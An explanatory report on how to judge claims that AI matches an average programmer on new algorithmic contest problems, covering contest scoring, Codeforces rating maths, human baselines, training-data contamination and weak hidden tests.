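# Forecasts, tests and bets on AI matching working programmers at new algorithmic problems

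## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Programming contests give people short, precisely stated problems and rank contestants by what their programs can solve. AI developers have run their systems on the same problems since 2021, and forecasters have tried to predict when a machine would solve them as well as an ordinary programmer. The comparison reached a wide audience on 2 February 2022, when the technology site Slashdot (2022) relayed a story from The Verge. According to the headline, DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had said that its "New AI Coding Engine is as Good as an Average Human Programmer". The engine, AlphaCode, takes a contest problem in English and produces a program to solve it.

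In *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind made the narrower claim that the system performed at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a website that holds regular contests. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that the company had never made the claim in the headline. The headline could mean any of three things, each of which needs quite different evidence.

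The narrowest claim is that AlphaCode matched the median contestant. Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), estimating that it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of entrants over ten contests.

A second reading is that AlphaCode matched the median working programmer, meaning the median among people paid to write software, whether or not they have trained for contests. DeepMind did not test such a group. Li and colleagues call the people who enter contests "a self-selected subset of all programmers". Entrants could be better or worse at these problems than working programmers, since they practise this kind of puzzle but many are still students. Gizmodo reported that a later version of the paper, in the journal *Science*, likened AlphaCode to a "novice programmer" with a few months to a year of training, which is less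 than the median professional has.

The widest reading is that AlphaCode could do a programmer's job. Slashdot cautioned in its summary that contest skills may not represent the tasks an average coder faces, and many of the site's readers went further. One self-described enterprise developer cared less about puzzles than about sensible variable names, the company's style guide, automated tests and modular code. Another thought the hard part of any project was getting a precise specification from people who are unsure what they want, and that writing the code was then nearly trivial. If that reader is right, contests leave out most of the job, because every contestant receives a finished specification.

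Since then, AI has surpassed the best human contestants. Understanding AI, in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), reported that an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, described a system that outscored the top human on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics problems. Systems this strong almost certainly beat a median working programmer at new algorithmic problems. The dispute is now about when AI first did so and what that shows. On programming as a job, Understanding AI judged that human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet".

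### What an algorithmic problem is

An algorithmic problem is a short, fully specified task whose solution is a program. The program must give correct output within set limits on time and memory, and these limits are often what make the problem hard.

Suppose a shop has a list of its takings for each of N days, and its accountant has Q questions of the form "How much did the shop take in total from day a to day b?" N and Q can each be as large as 100,000. The program has to read the list and the questions and print the answers. Apart from the shop story, this is a standard exercise from *Introduction to Prefix Sums*, a lesson on USACO Guide, a training site for programming contestants. The lesson illustrates the exercise with the list 1, 6, 4, 2, 5, 3.

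The obvious program goes through the list afresh for every question. For days 2 to 5 it adds 6 + 4 + 2 + 5 and prints 17. This method is always correct but can be slow, because a question can span the whole list. In the worst case, the program does about 100,000 additions for each of 100,000 questions, or 10 billion operations. The USACO Guide cautiously estimates that a grading server performs 100 million operations a second, and the contests it prepares people for usually allow a C++ program two seconds. At that speed the obvious program would need about 100 seconds, and on a server five times as fast it would still need 20.

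A faster program computes running totals once, before answering any questions. Starting from zero, the totals for the list above are 0, 1, 7, 11, 13, 18, 21. The takings from day 2 to day 5 are the total up to day 5 minus the total up to day 1, which is 18 − 1 = 17. If P(i) is the total for the first i days, the answer to any question is P(b) − P(a − 1). Building the totals takes 100,000 additions and each question takes one subtraction, so the program does about 200,000 operations altogether, one fifty-thousandth of the slow program's work, and finishes in roughly two thousandths of a second. Doubling both N and Q quadruples the work of the slow program but only doubles that of the fast one.

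The idea is usually harder to find in contest problems. Li and colleagues reprint one of medium difficulty, called "Backspace". Given two strings of letters, s and t, the program must decide whether someone could end up with t by typing out s while pressing Backspace in place of some of its letters. Each letter of s can be typed or replaced, so a string of 100,000 letters allows 2 to the power of 100,000 ways of typing it, which is too many to try. The solution is to work from the end. If the last letters of s and t match, the program moves one place left in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, which also deletes the letter before, so the program skips two letters of s and compares again. If it finds a match for every letter of t, the answer is yes. This takes only one pass through s, but the problem statement gives no hint about reading backwards. Mike Mirzayanov,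 who founded Codeforces, told DeepMind that inventing the algorithm is the most difficult part of even simple contest problems.

### How contests judge a program

A problem statement normally comes with one or more sample inputs and their correct outputs. The verdict depends on hidden tests, further inputs that the solver never sees. The contest server runs the submitted program on each of them and judges it on its output and running time, not on the clarity or style of its code. Good hidden tests include awkward cases (a question about a single day, say) and inputs of the largest permitted size, so the slow shop program would pass the samples but run out of time on the largest inputs. Contestants learn whether a submission passed, but usually little about why it failed.

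Contests differ in how they score a program that solves only part of a problem. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly world contest for school students, gives partial credit, so a contestant's total is not a count of problems solved. Organisers divide each problem into subtasks with their own constraints and points. The slow shop program might earn the points for a subtask with at most 1,000 days and 1,000 questions, where it needs only a million operations. Under IOI 2026's *Contest rules*, a contestant also keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. In the rules' example, a contestant's first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and the second earns 0 and 40. The final score is 70, although each program alone would score only 40.

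The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, gives no partial credit. Judges at the World Finals accept or reject each program, and they would reject the slow shop program as "time-limit exceeded".

Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also give credit only for complete solutions, though they weigh problems differently. The table compares the four settings, using the IOI and ICPC rules, the default Codeforces rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, and the page for AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* contest.

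| Setting | Who competes | Time and problems | Credit | Cost of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, standard round | Anyone who registers | 2 hours, 5 problems by default | Whole problems; points fall as time passes | 50 points, if the contestant later solves the problem |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division | 12 invited finalists | 7 hours, 5 problems in 2026 | Whole problems, worth 900 to 2,500 points each | 5 minutes on the time that breaks ties |
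| IOI | School students, competing individually | 5 hours on each of 2 days, 3 problems a day | Partial, up to 100 points a problem | None, but at most 50 submissions a problem |
| ICPC World Finals | Teams of three sharing one computer | 5 hours, 12 problems in 2025 | Whole problems, all counting equally | 20 minutes on the time that breaks ties, if the team later solves the problem |

Speed counts for most on Codeforces. In a 2024 guide for other users, djm03178 gives the formula for a standard round. A problem with starting value x, solved t minutes into a contest of d minutes after w wrong submissions, earns

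max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 1,000-point problem solved an hour into a two-hour round, after one wrong attempt, earns 1,000 − 240 − 50 = 710 points. The same solution in the first minute with no mistakes earns the full 1,000. Two entrants who solve exactly the same problems can therefore finish far apart, and a machine that answers in seconds collects points for quickness as well as for skill. From each contestant's rank the site computes a Codeforces rating, a score like a chess rating that rises and falls from contest to contest. Problems carry ratings on the same scale; "Backspace" has 1500.

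Codeforces verdicts are also provisional at first. During a standard round, the server runs only some of the tests, and contestants can win points by "hacking", which means finding an input that breaks a rival's program. The server runs the full set of tests after the round. Rounds for weaker contestants use a variant of the ICPC rules, with a penalty of 10 minutes instead of 20.

AtCoder's World Tour Finals have two divisions, so a bet on "winning at AtCoder" should name the division. Only the algorithm division sets algorithmic problems as defined above. In the heuristic division, there is no single correct output, and the best score wins. The *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* contest consisted of one open-ended problem, on which contestants could keep submitting improved programs without penalty.

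Medals are not a reliable common measure either. Ficek and colleagues note that the IOI awards gold to about the top twelfth of contestants, whereas the ICPC awards it to only four teams worldwide. Bronze ended at 12th place at the 2025 ICPC World Finals but extends to 20th under the 2026 rules, so a forecast of "a medal at the ICPC finals" became easier to fulfil without any change in the contestants or the machines.

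### What a fair test has to settle

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer to a problem that a person would have to solve, in which case its score overstates how well it can handle new problems. A problem is new if it was first published after the model's training data ends and is not a restatement of an older one.

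Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine who has won a bet or how a forecasting question is scored. If two people had bet in 2021 on whether AI would become "as good as an average programmer" without defining that phrase, both could have claimed the money in February 2022, one by comparing AI with the median contestant in programming competitions and the other by comparing it with a software engineer doing a day's work.

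Whoever writes such criteria, or sets a test, has five choices to make. DeepMind made all of them for AlphaCode.

- Which people set the standard? DeepMind compared AlphaCode with the entrants in ten Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. A sample of employed programmers would have answered a different question.
- Which problems, how hard, and how does anyone know that they are new? AlphaCode's training data stopped at 14 July 2021 and the ten contests took place that December.
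- Under what conditions does the machine work? This covers time, computing power, internet access, the number of submissions and the harness, which is the software around a model that lets it run code, use tools, retry and choose what to submit. In some of DeepMind's tests AlphaCode produced a million programs for a problem and submitted at most ten.
- What threshold counts as a match, and over how many contests? AlphaCode's estimated place ran from the top 21% in its best contest to the top 74% in its worst, so a test based on a single contest could have gone either way.
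- Which date counts? The contests were in December 2021, DeepMind announced the result on 2 February 2022, and *Science* published the paper on 8 December 2022. A bet has a window, the fixed period within which the event must happen, and if this one had closed at the end of 2021, the winner would depend on whether the criteria meant the date of the contests or the date of the announcement.

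## Choosing the human standard

How AlphaCode compared with human programmers in December 2021 depends on which people are counted. DeepMind estimated that it ranked in the top 54% of entrants in ten contests. Its results in those contests also implied a Codeforces rating of 1238, which put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. A bet that AlphaCode would beat the median person would therefore have narrowly lost if the comparison was with contest entrants, but easily won if it was with recent users.

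The gap probably comes from how each figure counts people. The contest figure counts a person once for each of the ten contests they entered, which gives more weight to regulars, who tend to be stronger. The user figure counts everybody once, including newcomers, whose ratings start low and take several contests to catch up with their ability.

The figure also depends on the date. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, tabulated the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024. The median was 1073, and a rating of 1238 was in about the top 38%.

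### Contestants and people paid to program

Contestants choose to enter, so people who dislike timed puzzles stay away and people who keep finishing near the bottom have little reason to return, but companies employ both groups as programmers.

Most have also practised. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users who had either reached a rating of 1400 or competed in the finals of the ICPC or IOI. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they averaged roughly 60 to 90 practice submissions a quarter. They are keener than the site's median user, but the figure gives an idea of how much regulars practise. A contestant with this much practice recognizes within seconds that the shop problem is an exercise in running totals. A programmer who maintains a payroll system may never have needed the technique and would have to invent it.

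Many contestants are students, who have taken an algorithms course recently but have spent less time than working programmers finding mistakes in their own code. DeepMind notes that similar problems are common in job interviews, so working programmers have usually seen some too.

Practice at contest problems probably matters more here than years of general programming experience. If so, the median working programmer would finish below the median contestant, and AlphaCode may already have outperformed that programmer in 2021. The later comparison of AlphaCode to a novice with a few months to a year of training suggests the opposite. Only results from a sample of working programmers could show which is right.

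### From a place in the standings to a rating

A Codeforces rating at least puts people, problems and machines on one scale. As Codeforces defines it, a problem's rating is the rating of a person who would have an even chance of solving it in a typical round. For other people the chance follows the formula used for chess ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

where r is the person's rating and d is the problem's. A person rated 1200 who faces a problem rated 1600 is 400 points short, so P = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With the ratings the other way round, the chance is 91%. "Backspace", the medium problem described earlier, is rated 1500, so the median user of November 2024 would have had only about an 8% chance of solving it during a round.

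The formula also runs backwards. If a person solves a share p of problems rated d, the matching rating is

r = d + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

so someone who solves 60% of problems rated 1200 is performing like a contestant rated about 1270.

Real problems fit the curve only roughly. The Codeforces user greateric points out that some problems are "hit or miss" because they depend on a single insight, which a strong contestant may miss and a weak one may find. The chance of solving such a problem rises more slowly with rating than the formula implies. Problem ratings can also mislead when a problem comes from a round for weaker contestants. A 2020 post, *Setting problem difficulties*, describes a problem from such a round that was rated 2600, although unofficial entrants rated 2600 had solved the whole set in about an hour.

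Placing a machine on the scale takes a few more steps, because a contest produces a ranking rather than a series of one-to-one games. Quan and colleagues set out a method that others have since adopted. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply it as follows.

1. The model writes N programs for each problem, usually eight, and a judge marks each one right or wrong. Call the number of correct programs k.
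2. In a real contest the model would submit them one at a time and stop at the first success. If the order is random, the k correct programs divide the N − k wrong ones into k + 1 groups of equal expected size, and only the first group comes before a success. The expected number of wrong submissions is therefore (N − k)/(k + 1). With one correct program in eight, that is 7/2, or 3.5.
3. At 50 points per wrong submission, a 1,000-point problem solved once in eight tries earns 1,000 − 175 = 825. A problem with no correct program earns nothing and costs nothing.
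4. The total score gives the model a place m in the standings among the n people who took part.
5. The model's rating is the value of R for which the expected number of people ahead of it equals m:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ is the rating of each human entrant before the contest. The sum falls steadily as R rises, so a computer can find R by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

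Suppose 1,000 people all rated 1200 enter a contest and the machine comes 91st. Ninety people beat it, so each had about a 9% chance of doing so. A contestant rated 400 points below an opponent has that chance of beating them, so the machine's rating is 1600.

Codeforces rates people slightly differently. After each contest, according to the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, it works out a target rating from a person's expected and actual places, then moves the old rating halfway towards it, with further adjustments to limit inflation. A person's rating therefore depends on earlier contests, whereas Quan and colleagues treat each contest separately and average the results. They also assume that the model submits within the first minute and so loses no points for time.

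The Codeforces rating system is a convention. There is no standard way to apply chess ratings to contests with thousands of entrants, and *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes the Codeforces version as using ad hoc heuristics and lacking a published statistical justification.

### How far one model's rating swings

Wang and colleagues rated their 14-billion-parameter model on 51 Codeforces rounds from the first seven months of 2025. Its ratings average a little over 1900 but range from 938 to 2673. Both extremes come from Division 1 rounds, which are for contestants rated 1900 or more. In Round 1024, the model failed all eight tries at every problem and came last of 857, which gave it its lowest rating, below the site's median. In Round 1028, it solved two problems and came 135th of 956, which gave it its highest rating, in the site's top 1%.

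The type of round also affects the model's rating. In two Division 3 rounds, which are for contestants rated up to 1600, the model came first of 24,140 and 22nd of 24,247, and received a rating of 1699 both times. The equation alone cannot produce this, since first place would have earned a rating of about 2750 if all 24,140 entrants had been rated 1000. The published ratings seem to have a ceiling in each division, about 1700 in Division 3 and 2200 in Division 2, so a strong model's average depends partly on how many easy rounds the testers included.

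Most of the models that Quan and colleagues tested also had ratings that varied widely between contests, with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to around 50 points, but AlphaCode entered only ten contests. If its results had a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard error of its rating would be about 126 points. A range of one standard error either side of 1238 would run from about the 53rd to the 72nd percentile of the 2024 table.

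These errors no longer affect whether the best current models beat the median user. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, used the same method to rate three recent models at 2700 to 2850 without any special harness, though on rounds from 2024 that the models may have seen in training. The errors still matter for estimating when models first passed the median user, and for any bet whose threshold is close to a model's true level.

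### Tests against ordinary programmers

Very few people have compared machines directly with programmers who are not contest regulars. The best-documented case involves one such programmer, who worked through Advent of Code 2024, a set of daily puzzles published each December, without help from AI. On 26 December, before new models could have trained on published solutions, the programmer gave the same puzzles to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received both parts of a puzzle at once and had to return a single Python script that printed the right answers within five minutes of starting. The programmer solved far more than any of the models.

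These puzzles are easier than most contest problems. According to a forum post, *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023* (2023), a computer science graduate should manage all but one or two in a couple of hours each. That makes the models' defeat more striking, but the conditions favoured the programmer, who could run a program and fix it if it failed. The models had one try and could not run anything. Many of their scripts crashed or ran out of time, and the programmer thought a review would probably have fixed the crashes. No model could outscore the programmer either, because the programmer had correct answers only to the puzzles he or she had solved. The test also left out the reasoning models of the day, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

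A second trial suggests how much allowing only one try mattered. In *Advent of Code 2024*, jackpal (2024), an engineer at Google, found that a language model solved 29 of 49 puzzles from the description alone. It solved eight more with simple debugging help and another seven with strong hints, leaving five unsolved. Three months later, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Performance on Advent of Code 2024 Puzzles*, jackpal (2025) reported that a newer model was very good at the same puzzles, which by then had been public long enough to be in its training data.

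Studies based on contests include many more people, but these people are again contestants. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, compared several models with entrants in LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks contests. Programmers use LeetCode to prepare for job interviews, so its entrants may resemble working programmers more than Codeforces entrants do. GPT-4 ranked above the 90th percentile in 18 of 26 contests. Most other models ranked around the 60th percentile, which Hou and Ji took to be the level of an average human programmer. More than 40% of the entrants failed even the easiest task.

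On Codeforces, models of that period looked much weaker. Quan and colleagues gave a November 2024 version of GPT-4o a rating of 668, at about the 22nd percentile. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (2024), which entered models in nine contests on Codeforces and LeetCode, also found that they did worse on Codeforces. The studies used different model versions and prompts, so the choice of site cannot explain all of the gap between the 90th percentile and the 22nd. Still, people in 2024 could have cited a respectable study to support either the claim that AI had passed the average programmer or the claim that it was nowhere near.

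Some researchers use a site's own statistics as the human baseline instead of contests. *Think Outside the Code* (2023) lists LeetCode users' success rates as 72.2% on easy problems, 37.7% on medium ones and 7.0% on hard ones. The paper's ChatGPT-based system did worse than the users at all three levels with one attempt per problem, but better at all three with five.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of what individual people can do. LeetCode's rate is a share of submissions, so a person who fails four times and then succeeds contributes one success in five, despite having solved the problem. The rate also leaves out people who read a problem and gave up without submitting anything. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), which still uses acceptance rates as its human reference, found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.36 between them and the success of the models it tested. A problem's difficulty for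 people is thus only weakly related to its difficulty for models, and a different selection of problems could change who comes out ahead.

One person's results from one December, an engineer's trial without a human score, and rankings of people who chose to join a puzzle site are thin evidence for a claim about working programmers. None of these studies tested a sample of paid programmers and a machine on the same new problems.

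### Contestants who use AI

The human side of the comparison is also changing. Codeforces rounds are online and unsupervised. The site has prohibited AI tools during contests since 14 September 2024, but according to Yao it cannot check whether contestants comply and does not enforce the rule. Earlier, the organiser of Advent of Code barred ChatGPT users from submitting answers until the daily leaderboard was full, but could not enforce the rule.

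Yao looked for three signs of AI use in how people practise: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Practice shifted in this direction among users who joined in the years when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then ChatGPT appeared. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the timing does not closely match either release and Yao could not observe AI use directly.

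The effect would be hard to see in the ratings, because a rating measures a person's standing among the other contestants. If AI lifts everybody's results by the same amount, no rating moves. A machine rated 1238 in 2026 might therefore have outscored people who were using AI themselves, which is harder than what AlphaCode did. AI may also be making unaided contestants weaker, if people who practise with it learn less. Among users who had not reached the ICPC or IOI finals, Yao found that those with stronger traces of AI in their practice gained slightly less rating, about 18 points less for each standard deviation increase in those traces.

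Old archives do not escape the problem for long. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) reports that programs written by OpenAI's o1-mini ran faster than 63% of earlier LeetCode submissions, on the assumption that people wrote most of those. The assumption gets weaker every year. (The figure also concerns how fast the programs ran, and not how many problems the model could solve.)

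Contests held before ChatGPT's release are a cleaner baseline, but their problems are old enough that they may be in the models' training data. The ICPC and IOI finals still use new problems and supervise contestants, who work without AI. Those contestants are among the best in the world, however, so their results can't be used to locate the median.

### Sampling paid programmers

Anyone who wants to know how typical working programmers perform will have to recruit some. The design below is one way to do it.

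Recruitment matters most. The organiser should first define the population, for example people in a given country who spend at least half of their paid hours writing software, and draw names at random from the staff lists of varied employers or from a labour-force survey. An advertisement on a programming site would attract a disproportionate number of people who enter programming contests. For the same reason, the invitation should offer payment for taking part in a study of programming and not mention puzzles. The organiser should publish the number of refusals and compare the volunteers' age, experience and type of employer with official statistics. Former contestants who are drawn should stay in the sample, since they are working programmers too.

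The organiser should pay participants their usual hourly wage, plus a bonus for each problem solved. With a flat fee, some would give up early, which would make the AI look better than it is. If the organiser paid only for solutions, people who expected to fail would not take part.

An hour per problem is generous by contest standards, but the aim is to measure what people can solve rather than how quickly. If the organiser records when each solution arrives, readers can work out the result for any shorter limit. Participants also need a practice session of two or three unscored problems. Otherwise some will fail because they misread the input format or don't know that a correct but slow program scores nothing. Further training would make them contestants rather than typical working programmers, though it would be interesting to train a separate group for twenty hours and see how much of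 the contestants' lead disappears.

Participants should work under supervision, in a language they know and with its documentation, but without AI. So many programmers use AI at work that one without it is no longer typical, but if participants used it, the test would partly compare one AI system with another.

The problems must match the participants' ability. If the median participant solves none of them, a machine needs only one success to win, and the result means very little. A pilot with a few dozen people would show which problems about 30% to 70% of participants can solve. Since 100 problems are too many for one person, each participant could take ten from a pool of 100. With 200 people, every problem would get 20 attempts, and the rating formula could then place everyone on a single scale to find the median. The test would take 2,000 paid hours, costing $120,000 at $60 an hour before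 bonuses.

The pool needs to be this large because of sampling error. For a solver with a true solve rate p, the 95% margin on n problems is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a solve rate of 60%, the margin of error is ±21 percentage points with 20 problems and ±10 with 100. Recruiting more people does not reduce it, because it comes from which problems happened to be in the test. Giving the machine and the people the same problems removes some of this error, but not all, because the problems that are hard for the machine differ from those that are hard for people.

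Under the rating formula, a score of 60% on 20 problems, all rated 1200, is compatible with any rating from about 1120 to 1450. On the November 2024 table, that range runs from the 53rd percentile to the 83rd. With 100 problems, the range narrows to between 1200 and about 1350, or roughly the 59th percentile to the 71st.

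## Choosing problems that are new and tests that are sound

Using more problems reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a score that is too high because the AI has seen the problems before or the hidden tests accept wrong programs. Both faults have inflated published results.

### Three meanings of "new"

A problem can be new because it was first published after the model's training data ends. Anyone can check the dates, but the "knowledge cutoff" that developers give may be the wrong one to use, because it usually refers to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper on a physics olympiad, points out that developers may add later material in post-training, the stages that follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its developers could have trained it on the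 olympiad of July 2025. The release date is a safer limit, but a model that can search the web can also look up any solution published before the test.

"New" can also mean that a problem isn't an older one in different words. Suppose a setter replaces the shop's takings with hourly readings from a water meter, and asks how much water a house used between hour a and hour b. Running totals still solve the problem, even if it first appeared yesterday.

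Researchers look for restatements by converting each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finding the older problems with the closest embeddings. Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, did this for CodeContests, the problem set that DeepMind built for AlphaCode. They found that 81 of its 165 test problems had at least one similar problem among the 13,328 in the training set, even though all the test problems are more recent. Similar problems can need different solutions, so someone still has to judge whether solving the older problem would be enough to solve the newer one. The search also can't prove that there are no restatements, especially as most developers keep their training data secret.

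Under the strictest definition, a new problem needs an idea that no known solution contains. No test can check this directly, and the nearest substitute is expert judgement. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), olympiad medallists labelled 584 problems by whether the main difficulty was knowing a technique, working through a long derivation or spotting a single key observation. Problems that depend on an observation seem the likeliest to need an original idea, and the models of early 2025 did worst on them. But "Backspace" also depends on one observation, that it helps to work from the end, and experienced contestants have met that idea many times.

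For a comparison with working programmers, the problems should be recent and should not restate older ones, but they need not require original ideas, since programmers reuse known techniques too. Models have far more examples to draw on, though. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three maths questions of one kind with a model that has seen 10,000. The second model may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern to answer the next question. This matters for a claim about how a machine reasons, but much less for a bet on whether it can solve the problems.

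### GPT-4 before and after September 2021

The best-known evidence that a problem's publication date matters comes from *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 4,957 Codeforces problems published between 2010 and November 2023. GPT-4 wrote C++ programs from the problem statements, and the researchers submitted them to Codeforces, so weak tests can't explain the results. OpenAI had said that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

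| Problem ratings | Problems | Solved with one program, to September 2021 | Solved with one program, later | Solved by at least one of five, to September 2021 | Solved by at least one of five, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 1,683 | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| 1200–1600 | 1,821 | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| 1700–2400 | 1,453 | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

If all the easiest problems had been rated 950, the rating formula would give GPT-4 a rating of about 1200 on the older ones and about 600 on the later ones. In the November 2024 table, the first rating is above the median Codeforces user's and the second is in the bottom quarter.

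Old problems also distorted comparisons between models. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73% and DeepSeek-Coder, an open model specialised in code, solved 23%. On later problems, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder solved 12.5%.

Memorization is probably the main cause of the drop, because a gradual change in difficulty would not make GPT-4's scores fall suddenly at its own training cutoff. But problems with the same rating may also have become harder for models over the years, which could explain part of the drop. DeepSeek-Coder's scores did decline gradually with later release dates.

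### Contamination in later models

Researchers who repeated this comparison on later models found smaller effects, and sometimes none. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applied a date-based test to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds contest problems. It found significant signs of leakage for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at its own cutoff but not at the other's. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% higher on maths contests from before its cutoff than on later ones, though some contests showed the reverse. *Test of Time* (2025) reports no drop after the cutoff for eight models on maths and physics questions spanning 26 months, and argues for rethinking what such comparisons can show.

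A drop in scores after a model's training cutoff can also have causes other than contamination. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, tested models on 400 contest problems from 2024 and 56 from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025, solved 33.7% of the 2024 problems and 25.0% of the 2025 ones. But GPT-4o also fell, from 4.9% to 1.3%, and Baggio and colleagues give its cutoff as September 2023, before either set appeared. The 2025 problems were probably just harder. Comparisons of scores before and after a cutoff should therefore include a control model whose training ended before either group of problems appeared.

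Searching the training data is more direct, but it is possible only where developers publish the data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. For 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set, they found at least one item that posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the key insight. Easier problems were more likely to have such a match, which is a problem for a test aimed at the median programmer. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the Codeforces matches.

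Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on reworded items from half of a benchmark and found that scores could rise on the other half too. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the gain was 10 to 11 percentage points when reworded items were as common as they are in real training data. They did not run this experiment on Codeforces problems, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Some models have memorized whole benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have only been pre-trained, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises from 2021. After answering one exercise, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next ones in order, including the reference solutions and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the set, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Counting every reproduced exercise as a failure lowers ERNIE's score from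 100% to 3.7%. The original score is no evidence of skill, although the lower one is too harsh, since the model could presumably solve some of the exercises without having memorized them.

Hidden tests can also leak. The same paper cites an audit in which another model, Kimi K3.1, stated rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. It did this in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did.

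Researchers still use old problem sets. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CodeContests, and acknowledges that the results combine retrieval with reasoning. Such results can show what a model fails at, but they should not settle a bet on new problems. Contamination can't explain the best recent contest results, because those systems worked on unpublished problems.

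### Where to find fresh problems

The table compares five sources from the point of view of someone organising a test.

| Source | Cost | Secrecy | Difficulty | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest rounds | Low | Good until the round starts; solutions appear soon after it | From beginners' problems to ones that defeat almost everyone | Thousands per round, but unsupervised |
| Olympiad tasks, before release | Low, but the organiser needs early access | Good until release | Hard, with easier subtasks | Supervised, but from elite students |
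| Annual puzzle series, such as Advent of Code | Low | Good until each puzzle appears | Mostly easier than contests | Volunteers only, with little record of those who gave up |
| Continuously updated benchmarks | Very low | None; only the latest problems are fresh | Depends on the source contests | Sometimes, from the original contests |
| Privately commissioned sets | High | Good until first use | Whatever the organiser orders | None until the organiser recruits people |

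Running the AI model is usually the cheap part of a test. Zheng and colleagues had each model write one program per problem, which cost about 10 cents a problem for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and 30 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Codeforces would prohibit an organiser from entering a model in live rounds, but the organiser can still use the problems. Zheng and colleagues copied each problem during the contest, before any accepted solution or discussion was online. By Quan and colleagues' counts, the 13 Codeforces rounds in the two easiest divisions had about 100 problems in total in the six months to November 2024, so collecting 100 problems from these rounds would take half a year. The organiser would have to use a model released before the first round, and it might no longer be the best available by the last.

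Ficek and colleagues ran their system on the IOI 2026 problems before the problems were released, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant scored 498.27, and the threshold for gold was 361.12. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so it would not have counted for a bet that required an official result.

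Updated benchmarks are convenient, but they still contain old problems. An average over all 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench includes some that a recent model has probably seen. Each problem has a release date, and only those released after the model should count. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* recommends using contests from the last three to six months.

Commissioning problems gives the organiser the most control. If writing and checking a problem takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, 100 problems cost $200,000, on top of the $120,000 in participants' wages described earlier. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the problems, so the organiser should use each set only once or get a written agreement that the developer will not keep the problems or train on them.

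For a test of typical programmers, recent easy contest problems are probably the best value. The organiser has to recruit people anyway, so the lack of supervision on Codeforces does not matter. A commissioned set of problems makes more sense when a lot of money depends on the result, or when the test has to include a model released last week.

### How weak tests inflate scores

At least one bet on AI progress relied on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems released in 2021 with about 21 tests per problem. Li and colleagues, the AlphaCode team, manually checked one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow.

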